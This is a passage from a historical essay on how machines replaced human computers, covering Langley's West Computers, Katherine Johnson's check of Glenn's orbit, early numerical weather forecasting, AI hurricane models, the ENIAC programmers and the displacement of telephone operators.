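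Faster arithmetic also made it more worthwhile to automate the reading of data. NASA reports that staff at NACA's Cleveland laboratory transcribed measurements by hand until the early 1950s, when the laboratory introduced a "telereader" and other data equipment. The computing section then ran the new machines. Langley may have made this change at a different time, but the Cleveland case shows that machines could take over reading data while the people who had done it were still needed.

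On 5 May 1958 Floyd Thompson, Langley's associate director, dissolved the West Area unit. Thompson (1958), in *Memo from NACA Associate Director Floyd L. Thompson Regarding the Dissolution*, names its last ten members and their new posts:

| New post | Number of women |
|---|---|
| Wind-tunnel and hypersonic jet groups | 5 |
| Gas dynamics | 2 |
| Aerodynamics | 1 |
| Ground loads | 1 |
| Analytical Computing Branch | 1 (Dorothy Vaughan) |

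According to Smithsonian magazine, the West Computers joined the desegregated Analysis and Computation Division, which ran the laboratory's electronic computers. The memo, which is better evidence, lists only Vaughan as moving to a computing branch. The other nine went to research groups, where they may have continued to reduce data by hand, although the memo doesn't describe their duties. The unit was dissolved, but nobody on the list lost her job to a machine at that time.

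Thompson gives no reason for the closure beyond the memo's heading, "Change in research organization". Several explanations are plausible. Research groups had been taking people from the pools for years, and Katherine Johnson had spent only a few weeks in the West office before moving to flight research. Computing sections had gradually become more integrated, which left less reason for a separate black pool. Electronic machines may also have taken over the large calculations that research groups used to send to the West office. The machines probably contributed, but the memo does not show that they caused the closure.

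Vaughan learned Fortran, a language for writing programs largely as formulas, and helped other computers move into programming. She did not get another management post. Hand computing continued elsewhere at Langley, into the 1970s according to McLennan and Gainer and into the 1980s according to NASA's photograph caption. The dates may differ because of job titles. Langley hired Christine Darden as a computer in 1967, for example, but she had studied programming and did that work as well as computing.

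### Katherine Johnson and the Glenn check

Johnson, who had joined the space programme in 1958, calculated the path of the first American spaceflight in 1961. John Glenn's flight on 20 February 1962, the first by an American to orbit the earth, was harder to calculate, and NASA had programmed IBM computers to work out the orbit. Before the flight, Glenn asked for Johnson to check the computers' figures.

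Margot Lee Shetterly's *Hidden Figures* gives the fullest account of how Katherine Johnson checked the electronic computer's trajectory calculations for John Glenn's 1962 orbital flight. Johnson put the same starting numbers through the same equations on a desk calculator and worked out 11 quantities to eight significant digits. It took her a day and a half, and every figure matched the computer's.

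Johnson's check tested whether the program carried out the equations correctly. A programming mistake usually spoils every case, so working one complete case by hand has a good chance of exposing it. The check could not show that the equations were right, because Johnson used the same ones. It also could not cover the flight, when the machines had to recalculate the orbit from new tracking data far faster than anyone could by hand. Glenn still had to trust the computers during the flight, but the check gave him better grounds for doing so.

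By then Langley had used automatic machines for about 15 years, and NACA had been running the IBM 704 nearly five years before the flight. Nobody doubted that these machines were faster than Johnson. The delay in trusting them is harder to measure, because each new program can contain new mistakes even if the machine has performed well on other work. The IBM 7090, which calculated Glenn's orbit, was also fairly new. It had been announced in December 1958, according to the Computer History Museum's *Hidden Figures No Longer*.

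One astronaut's request shows that trust is a separate condition for replacing people. Even when a machine is faster and gives the right answer, a person whose life depends on that answer may still want someone he trusts to confirm it. The request does not establish that NASA's engineers shared the astronaut's doubts, and McLennan and Gainer describe no routine of repeating electronic results by hand. The check took one mathematician a day and a half, so demand for such checks could keep a few experts in work but not a whole computing pool.

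## Weather forecasting by human staff and by machine

Katherine Johnson could confirm Glenn's orbit by hand because anyone who solved the same equations correctly would get the same figures. But even with correct arithmetic, a weather forecast will be wrong if the equations leave out something important or the measurements of the current weather are poor. A machine could therefore calculate much faster than people and still produce worse forecasts.

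*Numerical Weather Prediction* (Shuman, 1977) describes how American forecasters worked after Congress created a national weather service in 1870. They plotted wind, temperature, cloud and rain on a series of charts, noted how storms were moving and changing, and mostly assumed that the trend would continue. They also used a few rules from physics and a lot of personal experience, but unlike human computers, they did little arithmetic.

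### Richardson's trial forecast

In 1904 the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed calculating the weather from the laws of physics. The British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson published a method for doing this by hand in 1922. He divided the map into squares about 200 km across, each the base of a column of air, and paired the columns so that one gave the pressure and its neighbour the wind. A human computer would use the differences between neighbouring columns to find how fast the pressure and wind were changing, multiply these rates by the length of a time step, and add the results to the old values to get the starting values for the next step. Moulton's method for artillery shells also worked in steps, but it tracked a single shell, whereas Richardson's had to track thousands of columns.

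Richardson tested the method during the First World War, between trips as an ambulance driver in France. He started from the weather at 7 a.m. on 20 May 1910 and calculated the changes in two columns. The resulting six-hour forecast was completely unrealistic.

A simple example shows how easily this could happen. If the wind enters one side of a column of air 200 km wide at 10 metres a second and leaves the other side at 9, the amount of air in the column grows by about 11% in six hours. This raises the pressure at the ground from 1,000 millibars to about 1,108. Real changes over six hours are usually a few millibars, because inflow in one place nearly cancels outflow in another. An error of one metre a second in the measured wind is enough to upset that balance.

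Meteorologists explain the failure in different ways. Lynch (1993), in *Richardson's Forecast-factory*, blames gaps and imbalances in the starting data and finds no flaw in the method. White, Yang and Tallapragada (2018), in *The Development and Success of NCEP's Global Forecast System*, blame both the data and a time step that was too long, while NOAA, the parent agency of the US weather service, blames the choice of equations. These explanations largely describe parts of the same problem, because Richardson's equations allowed very fast waves and the unbalanced data triggered them. The data were probably the main cause, since a long time step mainly causes errors when a calculation is repeated many times, and Richardson calculated only one new set of values.

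### Would 64,000 computers have been enough?

Richardson wrote that drawing up the forms and calculating the two columns took "the best part of six weeks". He guessed that a practised human computer might work ten times as fast, and that with three-hour time steps, 32 people could calculate one pair of columns fast enough to keep pace with the weather.

Richardson's figures are hard to reconcile. Thirty-two people working for three hours work a total of 96 hours, so Richardson, at a tenth of their speed, would have needed 960. Lynch points out that this is 40 days without sleep, and thinks Richardson more likely spent about ten hours a week on it for two years. If Richardson meant six 40-hour weeks, eight practised people could have computed a pair of columns in three hours.

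The number of columns is also uncertain. Richardson counted 3,200 for the globe and left out 1,200 in the tropics, where he thought the weather was often known in advance. He multiplied the remaining 2,000 by 32 people per column to get his total of 64,000.

| Estimate | Calculation | People at work at once |
|---|---|---|
| Richardson | 2,000 × 32 | 64,000 |
| Sydney Chapman, in a later edition of Richardson's book | 4 × 64,000 | 256,000 |
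| Lynch, whole globe | 6,400 pairs × 32 | 204,800 |
| Lynch, five times as fast as the weather | 5 × 204,800 | 1,024,000 |

Chapman noticed that Richardson's grid had four times as many columns as Richardson had counted, but overlooked that Richardson worked with pairs of columns. Lynch's explanation is that Richardson's 3,200 pairs covered only the Northern Hemisphere. Even then, the staff would have finished each forecast just as the weather arrived, so Lynch adds a version five times as fast.

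All these figures assume three-hour steps. In 1928 three mathematicians showed that a calculation of this kind breaks down unless the step is shorter than the time the fastest wave takes to travel from one grid point to the next. *Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation* (Charney, Fjortoft and von Neumann, 1950) puts the speed of these waves at about 300 metres a second. At that speed a wave crosses 200 km in 11 minutes, so Richardson's steps were about 16 times too long. With short enough steps, keeping pace with the weather over the whole globe would have taken about 3.3 million people working at once, and several times as many employed to cover nights and weekends.

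Richardson's estimate of 64,000 people was much too low for the method he described. He made no allowance for the speed people gain when each specializes in one operation, and the production line at Los Alamos later showed that this gain could be large. But specialization would have had to make his staff about 50 times as productive to reduce the number needed from 3.3 million to 64,000.

Richardson imagined the staff in a circular hall with a map of the world on its walls, where a conductor used coloured lights to keep them in time, but no weather service tried to build such a hall.

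### The ENIAC forecasts of 1950

John von Neumann obtained Navy funding in 1946 for a weather project at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and the meteorologist Jule Charney came to lead it. Charney simplified the equations in a way that removed the fast waves. For the first test, the group chose the simplest version, the barotropic equation, which treats the atmosphere as a single layer. They applied it to the winds about 5.5 km up, where half the air lies above and half below.

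In this equation each parcel of air keeps its total spin as it moves. The total is the air's spin relative to the ground plus a share of the earth's rotation that increases towards the pole. In units of one hundred-thousandth per second, the earth's share is 9.4 at 40° north and 11.2 at 50° north. Air that leaves 40° with no spin relative to the ground must have a spin of −1.8 when it reaches 50°. The minus sign means it turns clockwise, which bends its path back towards the south. This is how the equation can reproduce the long waves in the upper winds, but it cannot generate a new storm from the contrast between warm and cold air, and it does not predict rain.

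Because the equations left out the fast waves, the group could use time steps of up to three hours, and a day's forecast could be done in as few as eight steps. Richardson's type of equation would have needed nearly 100.

Five meteorologists borrowed the ENIAC in 1950 because their own computer was late. *The ENIAC Forecasts* (Lynch, 2008) recounts that they reached Aberdeen on 5 March and worked for 33 days and nights with only brief interruptions. They made four 24-hour forecasts from weather charts for January and February 1949. Their grid had 304 points, 736 km apart at the pole, because the ENIAC could not handle more points.

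The ENIAC had too little memory for even one time step on this grid. It calculated part of the step and punched the results on cards, which people sorted, merged and fed back in for the next part. Each step needed 14 of these card operations, and the four forecasts used about 100,000 cards.

A 24-hour forecast on the ENIAC took about 24 hours. Charney and colleagues wrote that handling cards took much of this time, but they gave no figure. The four forecasts needed about a million multiplications and divisions, or about 250,000 per forecast. After its conversion the ENIAC could do perhaps 60 multiplications a second, so these operations would have taken about 70 minutes per forecast. Additions and other instructions would have taken more time, but handling cards probably still took most of the day. The group thought that with practice they could cut the total to 12 hours.

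The figure of 24 hours per forecast also excludes breakdowns. Four forecasts at that rate would take four days, so about 29 of the 33 days went to breakdowns, programming mistakes and experiments. The machine typically ran for only a few hours between failures.

### The staff that never existed

Von Neumann estimated that a human computer would need five years to repeat the ENIAC's calculations. The estimate is plausible because the multiplications and divisions alone would take more than a year at eight seconds each on a desk calculator.

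If a working year is 2,000 hours, five years comes to 2,500 hours for each of the four forecasts. About 104 people working around the clock could have finished one forecast in a day. With 40-hour weeks, that would require a staff of about 440, close to the size of the Mathematical Tables Project at its largest. The reduction from Richardson's 64,000 came entirely from a simpler equation and a coarse grid that covered only part of the globe, not from the machine.

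No such staff existed, and it would have been of little practical use. Its forecasts would have arrived as late as the ENIAC's, and finishing early enough to be useful would have required several times as many people. Charney and colleagues also warned that their method of solving the equation was unsuitable for hand computing. Meteorologists generally thought the barotropic equation was too crude for accurate forecasts until the ENIAC results surprised them. The ENIAC therefore replaced no computing staff, and its speed can only be compared with that of a hypothetical one.

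The group predicted machine speeds well. They expected the new Princeton computer to make a forecast in about half an hour on a grid twice as dense as ENIAC's. Two years later, Charney reported that the Princeton computer had repeated an ENIAC forecast in five minutes. If "twice as dense" means half the spacing, the finer grid would have four times as many points and need twice as many time steps, so the forecast would take about 40 minutes.

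### How good the first forecasts were

Charney and colleagues judged their four forecasts by eye, calling the first "uniformly poor" and the third the best. Lynch later repeated all four on a modern computer, using a reconstruction of the weather in 1949, and compared them with persistence, the assumption that the weather will not change.

He used two scores. One is the typical error in the height of the 500-millibar surface, the level that the group had forecast. The other, S1, measures errors in the slope of that surface, which largely determines the wind. Shuman (1979), in *Weather Prediction*, explains that an S1 score of 20 is nearly perfect and one of 70 is worthless.

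| Start of forecast | Height error, ENIAC method | Height error, persistence | S1, ENIAC method | S1, persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January 1949 | 113 m | 95 m | 61 | 62 |
| 30 January | 99 m | 115 m | 46 | 63 |
| 31 January | 93 m | 89 m | 46 | 58 |
| 13 February | 82 m | 81 m | 39 | 50 |

Judged by height error, a forecast of no change was better than the calculated forecast in three cases out of four. Judged by slope error (the S1 score), the calculated forecast was better every time, though only just on 5 January. The scores can disagree because wind depends on the slope, so a forecast that is too high everywhere by the same amount has a large height error but still predicts the wind correctly. If the true heights at three points are 100, 140 and 180, a forecast of 150, 190 and 230 is wrong by 50 at every point but has the right slope. A forecast of 120, 140 and 160 is closer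 at every point but has only half the slope. Forecasters cared more about wind than height, so S1 is probably the fairer test.

Richardson, who was still alive, showed his wife Dorothy the published maps and asked her whether each forecast was better than assuming no change. She thought the calculated forecasts were slightly better on average.

None of this compares the machine with an experienced forecaster. Beating persistence is a much lower standard, since a forecaster could also do it by expecting a storm to keep moving.

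### From worse than forecasters to better

Sweden began issuing regular machine forecasts in late September 1954, according to White and colleagues. The US Weather Bureau, Air Force and Navy set up a joint unit that year, and it issued its first forecast on 6 May 1955.

The unit's IBM 701 was easily fast enough. According to Shuman, it took 45 to 60 minutes to make a one-day barotropic forecast for the Northern Hemisphere, with about 4,000 grid points. But Morone and Gillis write in *The History of Numerical Weather Prediction* that the machine's forecasts were at first no competition for human forecasts. The unit had started with a three-layer model, the most sophisticated of its time, and found it of very little use. It then tried two layers, which also failed, and finally went back to a single layer.

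The single-layer model also failed at first, but its errors were easier to trace. By 1958 the unit had improved the numerical method and was also using a computer to turn scattered observations into starting values for the grid. Charney and colleagues had suspected in 1950 that hand-drawn charts were a weak point, because analysts paid more attention to the wind's direction than to its speed when drawing them. Part of the improvement in machine forecasts therefore came from automating an earlier stage of the work that people had done by hand.

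Lynch gives a more favourable account, in which evidence quickly accumulated that the single-layer model could match conventional forecasts. He describes research in several countries as well as daily forecasting, whereas the American accounts follow one unit that began with more complicated models. For the United States, 1958 is the best date for when machines became better than human forecasters at predicting the pattern of upper winds a day or two ahead.

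Shuman converts S1 into a percentage, 2 × (70 − S1), so that a worthless chart scores 0 and a nearly perfect one scores 100. On this scale, 36-hour forecasts of the upper winds over North America rose from about 30% (an S1 of 55) in the last years of hand forecasting to about 60% (an S1 of 40) by the late 1970s. However, the hand and machine forecasts come from different periods. The weather differed from year to year and observations improved, so some of the gain may have had other causes. Comparing hand and machine forecasts for the same days would have provided better evidence.

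By 1979 the weather service's computers were about 600 times as fast as the IBM 701, but a forecast still took about as long to run because meteorologists had used the extra speed for more detailed models.

### What forecasters did next

The early machine forecasts covered only the wind at one height, and people still had to work out what that wind meant for the weather at ground level. Experienced forecasters could often tell from the upper winds where a storm would form, although the equation the machine solved could not predict a storm forming.

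Forecasts of rainfall amounts improved in a different way. In September 1960 the national forecasting centre created a group of meteorologists who specialized in predicting rainfall from the machine's output. Shuman reports that forecast skill rose sharply at once, then hardly changed for about fifteen years. The machine had created a new job and made the meteorologists who did it more useful.

By the late 1970s the centre was sending out about 500 charts a day. Computers produced more than 85% of them without human help, and people adjusted the rest. This was about twenty years after machines became better than people at predicting the upper winds. Most of the charts went to meteorologists in 52 regional offices, who still wrote the public forecasts and used the charts as guidance.

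According to Morone and Gillis, forecasters who interpreted the machine's output consistently made it more accurate throughout the history of machine forecasting. If so, from 1958 on, the best forecasts usually came from a person working with a machine.

### AI and hurricane tracks

AI weather models have recently put that arrangement in doubt for tropical storm forecasts. They learn patterns from records of past weather instead of calculating each step from physical equations, as Richardson and Charney did. Google DeepMind announced such a model for tropical storms in June 2025, and forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center tested it during that year's hurricane season, according to Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025).

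In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, the centre's science officer describes that season as a time of experimentation. The results were good enough that forecasters began using DeepMind's model in official forecasts the same year. Meszaros (2026) notes in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that new models usually take years to refine.

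Over the whole 2025 Atlantic season, AI models beat the blends of physics-based models that forecasters relied on most. They also beat the centre's official track forecast at nearly every range, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). DeepMind's model was the most accurate. In 2026 it beat the official track forecasts again, in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry put its advantage at up to 30% for forecasts five days ahead, counting storms through 6 September. It roughly matched the official forecasts of storm strength.

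The 30% figure covers only part of a season, and the first Atlantic hurricane of 2026, Isaias, did not form until October, so any Atlantic storms in the comparison were weaker than hurricanes. Conventional models first forecast that Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana. Meszaros reports that DeepMind's model forecast the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore there, near Destin. Isaias alone is weak evidence of the model's skill, but its good results over two consecutive seasons are hard to attribute to luck.

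The official forecasters had the AI model's forecasts available when they made their own. In Morone and Gillis's account, people improved on the machine's output, but these forecasters would have done better on average, at least for the track, by copying the best model. They may have given the AI model too little weight because it was new, or because the older models disagreed with it. The best model is also easier to identify after a season than during one.

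*Nature* published a paper on DeepMind's model in August 2026. The model's three-day hurricane forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools, but people still issue the official forecast and decide when to warn people on the coast. Track-error scores do not measure how well they make that decision.

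## What happened to the workers

Weather forecasters kept their jobs after machines outperformed them, because someone still had to interpret the charts. Human computers had less work left, since arithmetic was most of their job. A small share of them became programmers, including the six women who first programmed the ENIAC.

### The jobs around the machines

Electronic computers needed several kinds of worker. A numerical analyst chose the method and studied how errors would build up, much as de Prony's mathematicians had done. A programmer broke the method into steps, and a coder wrote them as instructions for the machine. A keypunch clerk punched the data onto cards, and an operator set switches, fed in the cards and watched for faults. One person often did several of these jobs. Light points out in *When Computers Were Women* (1999) that the Army's ENIAC "operators" would now be called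 programmers.

Programming suited human computers because they already knew how to break down a long calculation and check it. At Aberdeen, each ENIAC programmer still had a desk calculator, which she used to work out what a test run should produce. Most keypunch clerks had not been human computers. *Abbate 2012*, a set of notes on a history of women in computing, places them in office data processing, a separate field.

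The same notes suggest that women could enter programming and operating easily because the jobs were new, so nobody yet thought of them as men's work. But Light mentions that men operated the Navy's Mark II computer at Dahlgren, Virginia.

### The six ENIAC programmers

In 1995 ten women who had computed for the Army or programmed the ENIAC sent their recollections to Barkley Fritz. Fritz, who had worked on the machine from 1948, included these recollections in *The Women of ENIAC* (1996). The women were remembering events from fifty years earlier, and accounts differ on how the Army chose the first programmers in 1945.

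Herman Goldstine told Light that he had picked six of the best computers. Lila Todd, who supervised one of the eight computing sections in Philadelphia, remembered that each supervisor had to name someone she could spare from urgent work. Supervisors could not apply. Jean Jennings remembered a meeting of about a dozen volunteers, followed by an interview in which Goldstine asked whether she was afraid of electricity. These accounts could describe stages of one process, but Goldstine can't have chosen from all the best computers if the supervisors were excluded.

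Luck also mattered. Jennings was the second reserve, and she got a place because one woman did not want to give up a nice apartment and the first reserve did not want to cut short a holiday. The other women chosen were Kathleen McNulty, Frances Bilas, Betty Snyder, Ruth Lichterman and Marlyn Wescoff. Snyder had a degree in journalism, and Wescoff had taken no mathematics at college.

Most of the group spent part of the summer of 1945 at Aberdeen learning to use punched-card machines. Back in Philadelphia they had no manual, no working ENIAC and at first nowhere to sit, so they learned by studying the circuit diagrams and questioning the engineers. Jennings thought this had taught them to trace a fault almost to the individual vacuum tube.

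The ENIAC programmers wrote the trajectory program in pairs. Wescoff and Lichterman calculated one trajectory by hand, exactly as the ENIAC would, so that the group could check the machine step by step. Snyder and Jennings put the program on the machine for its public demonstration in February 1946. The night before, the program worked except that it kept calculating after the shell should have hit the ground. Snyder realized the cause overnight and fixed the error in the morning by flipping one switch.

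Their later careers varied widely:

| Programmer | Left ENIAC work | Reason or next job | Later work in computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wescoff | December 1946 | To marry | Not given |
| Snyder | 1947 | Eckert and Mauchly's new company | Continuous until 1983 |
| Jennings | Early 1948 | The same company | Until 1951, then again from 1967 |
| Bilas | 1948 | Expecting her first child | No full-time work |
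| Lichterman | About 1949 | To marry | Not given |
| McNulty | Soon after the 1947 move to Aberdeen | Not given | Not given |

Fritz writes that all six left to get married, but his own details contradict this. Snyder left for an engineering job and married three years later, and Bilas kept working for a time after her wedding. Snyder is the only one of the six known to have had an unbroken career in computing. Grace Hopper, a leading early programmer, considered Snyder the best she had known.

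### Status and credit

Light argues that the six did skilled, original work that their employers ranked as clerical, and that this low rank helped keep them out of the history of computing. The Army hired McNulty, a mathematics graduate, at a "subprofessional" grade. Engineers and officers treated building the machine as men's work and programming it as an extension of women's computing. Ensmenger (2012), in *Women Were First Computer Programmers*, agrees that managers wrongly expected programming to need little skill.

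When the Army presented the ENIAC to the public, its press releases named Eckert, Mauchly and Goldstine but none of the programmers. The New York Times reported that the machine had solved in 15 seconds a problem that would have kept a trained man busy for several weeks. Light points out that the 15 seconds excluded the time women had spent setting up the problem. The newspaper's account of this speed crossover therefore omitted the people who did that work.

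The women's recollections describe specific technical problems, which is strong evidence that their work was skilled. Who deserves credit for the demonstration is less clear. Goldstine later wrote that he and his wife Adele, a mathematician who wrote the ENIAC's manual, had prepared it with "some help on the simpler problems" from the group. Jennings remembered that she and Snyder had prepared the trajectory program themselves. Both could be right, because the demonstration included several problems. Adele Goldstine stated in an affidavit that she had worked with the group on each problem they put on the machine, which suggests that she and the group shared more of the work than either account implies.

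Historians have objected mainly to popular versions of the story. An essay in Communications of the ACM complains that "the new conventional wisdom" is that women invented programming. Thomas Haigh, co-author of a history of the ENIAC, argued in a talk reported by The Pennsylvania Gazette that popular histories leave out many of the people whose work makes technology possible.

Jennings's own account supports the objection. She wrote that the Los Alamos physicists Metropolis and Frankel programmed the ENIAC's first large problem, with help from Mauchly and the Goldstines, while the six women set switches and connected cables. In Light's description, the physicists programmed on paper and the women programmed the machine. Whether the women were the first to program the ENIAC therefore depends partly on what counts as programming. They were probably the first people hired to do it as a regular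 job.

### What occupational counts can show

Women held 54% of US clerical jobs in 1940 and 62% in 1950, according to Labor Department figures that Light cites. We can learn almost nothing about human computers from these figures, because clerical work covered a broad range of jobs, including running office machines. A government dictionary of occupations from 1939–41 listed people who ran computing and calculating machines as entry-level clerks. The Army classed its human computers as subprofessional, and the Labor Department also recorded the title "engineering computer", so two women doing the same arithmetic could appear under different headings.

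The computing staffs were also tiny compared with these categories. Four of them add up to about 1,075 people: the New York tables project at its largest, everyone trained at Langley up to 1946, the wartime staff at Aberdeen, and the Los Alamos hand group. The 1930 census counted about 182,000 operators in the telephone industry, roughly 170 times as many. The computing total leaves out observatories and private companies, and the staffs did not all peak at the same time.

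Even an exact count of each occupation from 1940 to 1970 would not show what happened to individuals. If 100 computing jobs disappear and 100 programming jobs appear, all the human computers may have retrained as programmers, or all of them may have left the workforce while employers hired college graduates. Programming stayed open to women for many years, according to Ensmenger's account on the Clayman Institute for Gender Research website, but a woman who started programming in 1960 may never have been a human computer.

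A staff can also change completely while keeping its size. After the war, men rather than machines replaced the women who had left computing jobs at the National Bureau of Standards. Light reports that most of the openings went to returning servicemen.

### How a staff disappears without dismissals

An employer can eliminate a computing staff by retraining people, moving them to other departments or dismissing them. It can also stop hiring and wait for people to leave. According to AT&T memos, yearly turnover among telephone operators was as high as 40%. At that rate, a staff of 200 that hired nobody would shrink to 43 in three years and 16 in five. The decline would be slower in practice, because people who have stayed for years are less likely to leave, but the employer would need to dismiss few of them.

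The Army's computing unit in Philadelphia lost most of its people before the ENIAC could have replaced them. The unit had about 80 women in the spring of 1945. That November, a month before the ENIAC ran its first problem, the Army moved the unit to Aberdeen, and Todd remembered being one of the few who chose to go.

The end of the war also led to dismissals. An Army memorandum of January 1946 set out how the Aberdeen laboratory should choose whom to let go, and the FBI dropped many of the women it had hired as codebreakers. Anyone who looked only at the falling number of women could mistakenly attribute these dismissals to the new machine.

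Some employers had marriage bars, rules against hiring married women or keeping women who married. Aberdeen does not seem to have enforced one after the war. Bilas kept her job when she married, and Todd returned to the laboratory in 1951 after leaving to have a child. But employers still expected women to leave. In 1947 the University of Pennsylvania's engineering school hesitated over a contract that put Jennings in charge of a programming group. She realized that the school's research director was afraid she would become pregnant, and he signed only after she promised to work for several years.

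### The telephone operators

No known study traces what happened to individual human computers after they were displaced. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) examines the closest measured case, that of American telephone operators. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T and a few smaller companies installed switches that callers controlled by dialling, replacing many of the women who had connected local calls. Each changeover took a few minutes, but similar cities changed at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dialling in 1924 and Lowell, ten miles away, in 1939. These gaps made it possible to separate the effect of the machines from wider changes in women's work.

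The main analysis covers 2,845 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 had switched to dial service by 1940. Most women changed their surname when they married, so ordinary methods of matching census records miss them. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that genealogists had already linked to the census, and followed about 27,000 telephone operators for ten years. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood, then checked whether the gap between the two groups differed in cities that had switched.

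Operators in cities without dialling were about 24 percentage points more likely than their neighbours to be telephone operators ten years later, compared with about 16 points in cities that switched to dialling. Dialling therefore displaced about eight of every 100 operators, while roughly three-quarters would have left the job within ten years anyway.

Not all of those eight found something as good. Operators in cities that switched were about four percentage points less likely to be working, and about seven points less likely if they had been over 25 at the start. Those still working were about ten points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. This measure uses the typical pay of each occupation, so it misses pay cuts within an occupation.

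Data collected ten years apart can also miss short spells of hardship. A 1933 government survey covered 78 displaced operators a year after they lost their jobs. The telephone company had taken back 18, and 33 had found work elsewhere, which leaves 27 in neither group. Many had been unemployed for a time and then earned less.

Younger women did better. The number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50 to 80% after a city switched, but the share of young women in work hardly changed because more of them became secretaries and waitresses. The estimated change in employment was 0.03 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way. This makes a large fall in employment unlikely, but it is only weak evidence against a fall of about 0.7 points, which would match the loss of operator jobs. In cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall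 after the switch.

Human computers probably fared better on average than these operators. Dialling mostly created jobs for technicians, who were nearly all men, whereas electronic computers created programming jobs that used what human computers already knew. Many human computers also had degrees and were looking for work in the stronger economy after the war. However, they worked at a few sites, some of them remote, so a woman who lost her job might have to move to find similar work. The study also offers little evidence about Langley's West Computers, because AT&T did not hire black operators until after 1940.

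The finding about turnover is the most likely to apply to human computers. Most of them were also young women in jobs that people often left within a few years, so many would have gone before a machine could displace them. The harm therefore probably fell mainly on the older women who had made computing a career.

### Did the computers become programmers?

Many of the first programmers had been human computers, but this does not mean that many human computers became programmers. At Los Alamos, only about five people from a hand-computing group that once had 25 members went on to program the MANIAC.

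Becoming a programmer was easiest for people who already worked where a machine arrived, could move with it, and had a manager willing to release them. Homé McAllister went from hand computing to punched cards and then to the ENIAC, mostly because her superiors kept transferring her. Todd was too useful as a supervisor to be released in 1945 and didn't reach the ENIAC until 1951. Ruth Rauschenberger, another supervisor, moved to Aberdeen and worked on bombing tables until 1950, when she left to raise a family. The New York relief workers who could only add were probably much less likely to become programmers, though nobody seems to have traced them.

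Formal requirements rose as well. Marie Bierstein, who had studied French and Spanish, learned to program the ENIAC on the job. When the laboratory considered upgrading the programmers' positions, it urged her to take university mathematics courses. She said this was "to qualify for the job I already held". A human computer with a similar education who applied a few years later might not have been hired.

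The surviving accounts make the move into programming look more common than it was. At least nine women from the Philadelphia staff of about 80 went on to program the ENIAC, or about 11%. Fritz heard from all seven of them who were still alive, but from only two of the other 71 or so. Programmers therefore make up 78% of the Philadelphia women who contributed their recollections. The share of all the Philadelphia women who became ENIAC programmers is probably lower than 11%, because the count of 80 leaves out women who had already come and gone.

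Fritz reasonably looked for the ENIAC's programmers, since he was writing about that machine, but it would be a mistake to treat their careers as typical of human computers. Women who stayed in computing kept in touch with former colleagues and were easier to find fifty years later. Those who left in 1945 to teach, marry or take an office job had less reason to think anyone would want their story, and some never learned what the ENIAC was for.

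## When each crossover came: dates, costs and demand compared

Historians can trace few human computers after they left their jobs, but they can date much of what happened to the computing staffs. The table lists the five crossovers for each case. A range means that accounts conflict, the evidence is thin, or the date depends on which jobs one counts.

| Case | Speed | Whole-job | Cost | Workload | Staffing |
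|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables (Nautical Almanac Office) | 1928–29 | 1929 for the lunar work | 1929 for the lunar work, about 1953 for regular work | Unknown | Unknown; most tables went out of use by the late 1970s |
| Los Alamos | April 1944 | 1944–45 for implosion | Unknown | Unknown, probably 1944–52 | Mid-1950s |
| Aberdeen | 1935 | 1935–42 | 1947–50, by a rough estimate | 1942–49 | 1947–49 for trajectories, after 1950 for finishing the tables |
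| Langley | 1946–47 | 1946–47 for long equations, later for wind-tunnel data | Unknown | Unknown, probably the 1950s | 1958 for the West unit, 1970s or 1980s for the rest |
| Weather | 1950, against a hypothetical staff | No staff | No staff | No staff | No staff |

At every site where both dates are known, the speed crossover came first and the staffing crossover last. The gap was about 11 years at Los Alamos, 12 to 14 at Aberdeen, and about 12 at Langley if closing the West unit counts as the end. These gaps are similar partly because of the endpoints chosen. Langley still had people computing by hand in the 1970s or 1980s, at least 24 years after its relay calculator arrived. At Aberdeen, ignoring the differential analyzer and counting only electronic machines would move the start to the ENIAC's restart in August 1947 and shorten the gap to two years at most. By then, the end of the war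 had already reduced the staff.

By 1961 Aberdeen's computing laboratory employed 122 people, including 51 mathematicians, 15 electronics engineers and four punched-card operators. U.S. Army Ordnance lists no human computers among them, though the 38 maintenance and supporting staff may have included a few.

The whole-job and cost crossovers depended on the job at least as much as on the organization. Punched cards paid for themselves on the Nautical Almanac Office's lunar work more than twenty years before they did on its regular work, and Los Alamos kept doing small jobs by hand for years after it moved its implosion calculations to machines. A single date for a whole laboratory can therefore be wrong by a decade for much of its work.

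Only Comrie recorded what the same job cost by machine and by hand. For Aberdeen, the ENIAC's price of $486,804, spread over its eight years or so there, comes to roughly $61,000 a year. That would have paid about 30 human computers at $2,000 a year each, while the wartime staff numbered about 200. The ENIAC also needed a crew, electricity and constant repairs, but it probably still cost less than a staff that could match its output.

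Table making is an exception because its product disappeared, though machines took over some of the work first. Harvard's Computation Laboratory, which ran a large electromechanical calculator, issued at least eight volumes of tables between 1945 and 1948, six of them in 1947, according to a list in its *Proceedings of a Second Symposium on Large Scale Digital Calculating Machinery*.

Weather is an exception because no staff had ever calculated forecasts, so machines had no human computers to replace. It also has to be compared by forecast quality, which the table does not include. By that measure, machines passed people at forecasting the upper winds in about 1958.

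### The cost of a calculation since 1850

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimated the cost of calculation from the time people did it with pencil and paper. Pricing an operation instead of a machine lets us compare computers that have almost nothing else in common, as The Shape of Code's *How has the price of a computer changed over time* (2025) points out.

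Nordhaus gave a speed of 1 to a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80. For the oldest machines he relied mainly on the time they took to add. For later ones he used formulas that also count memory and multiplication. The simplest, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, is:

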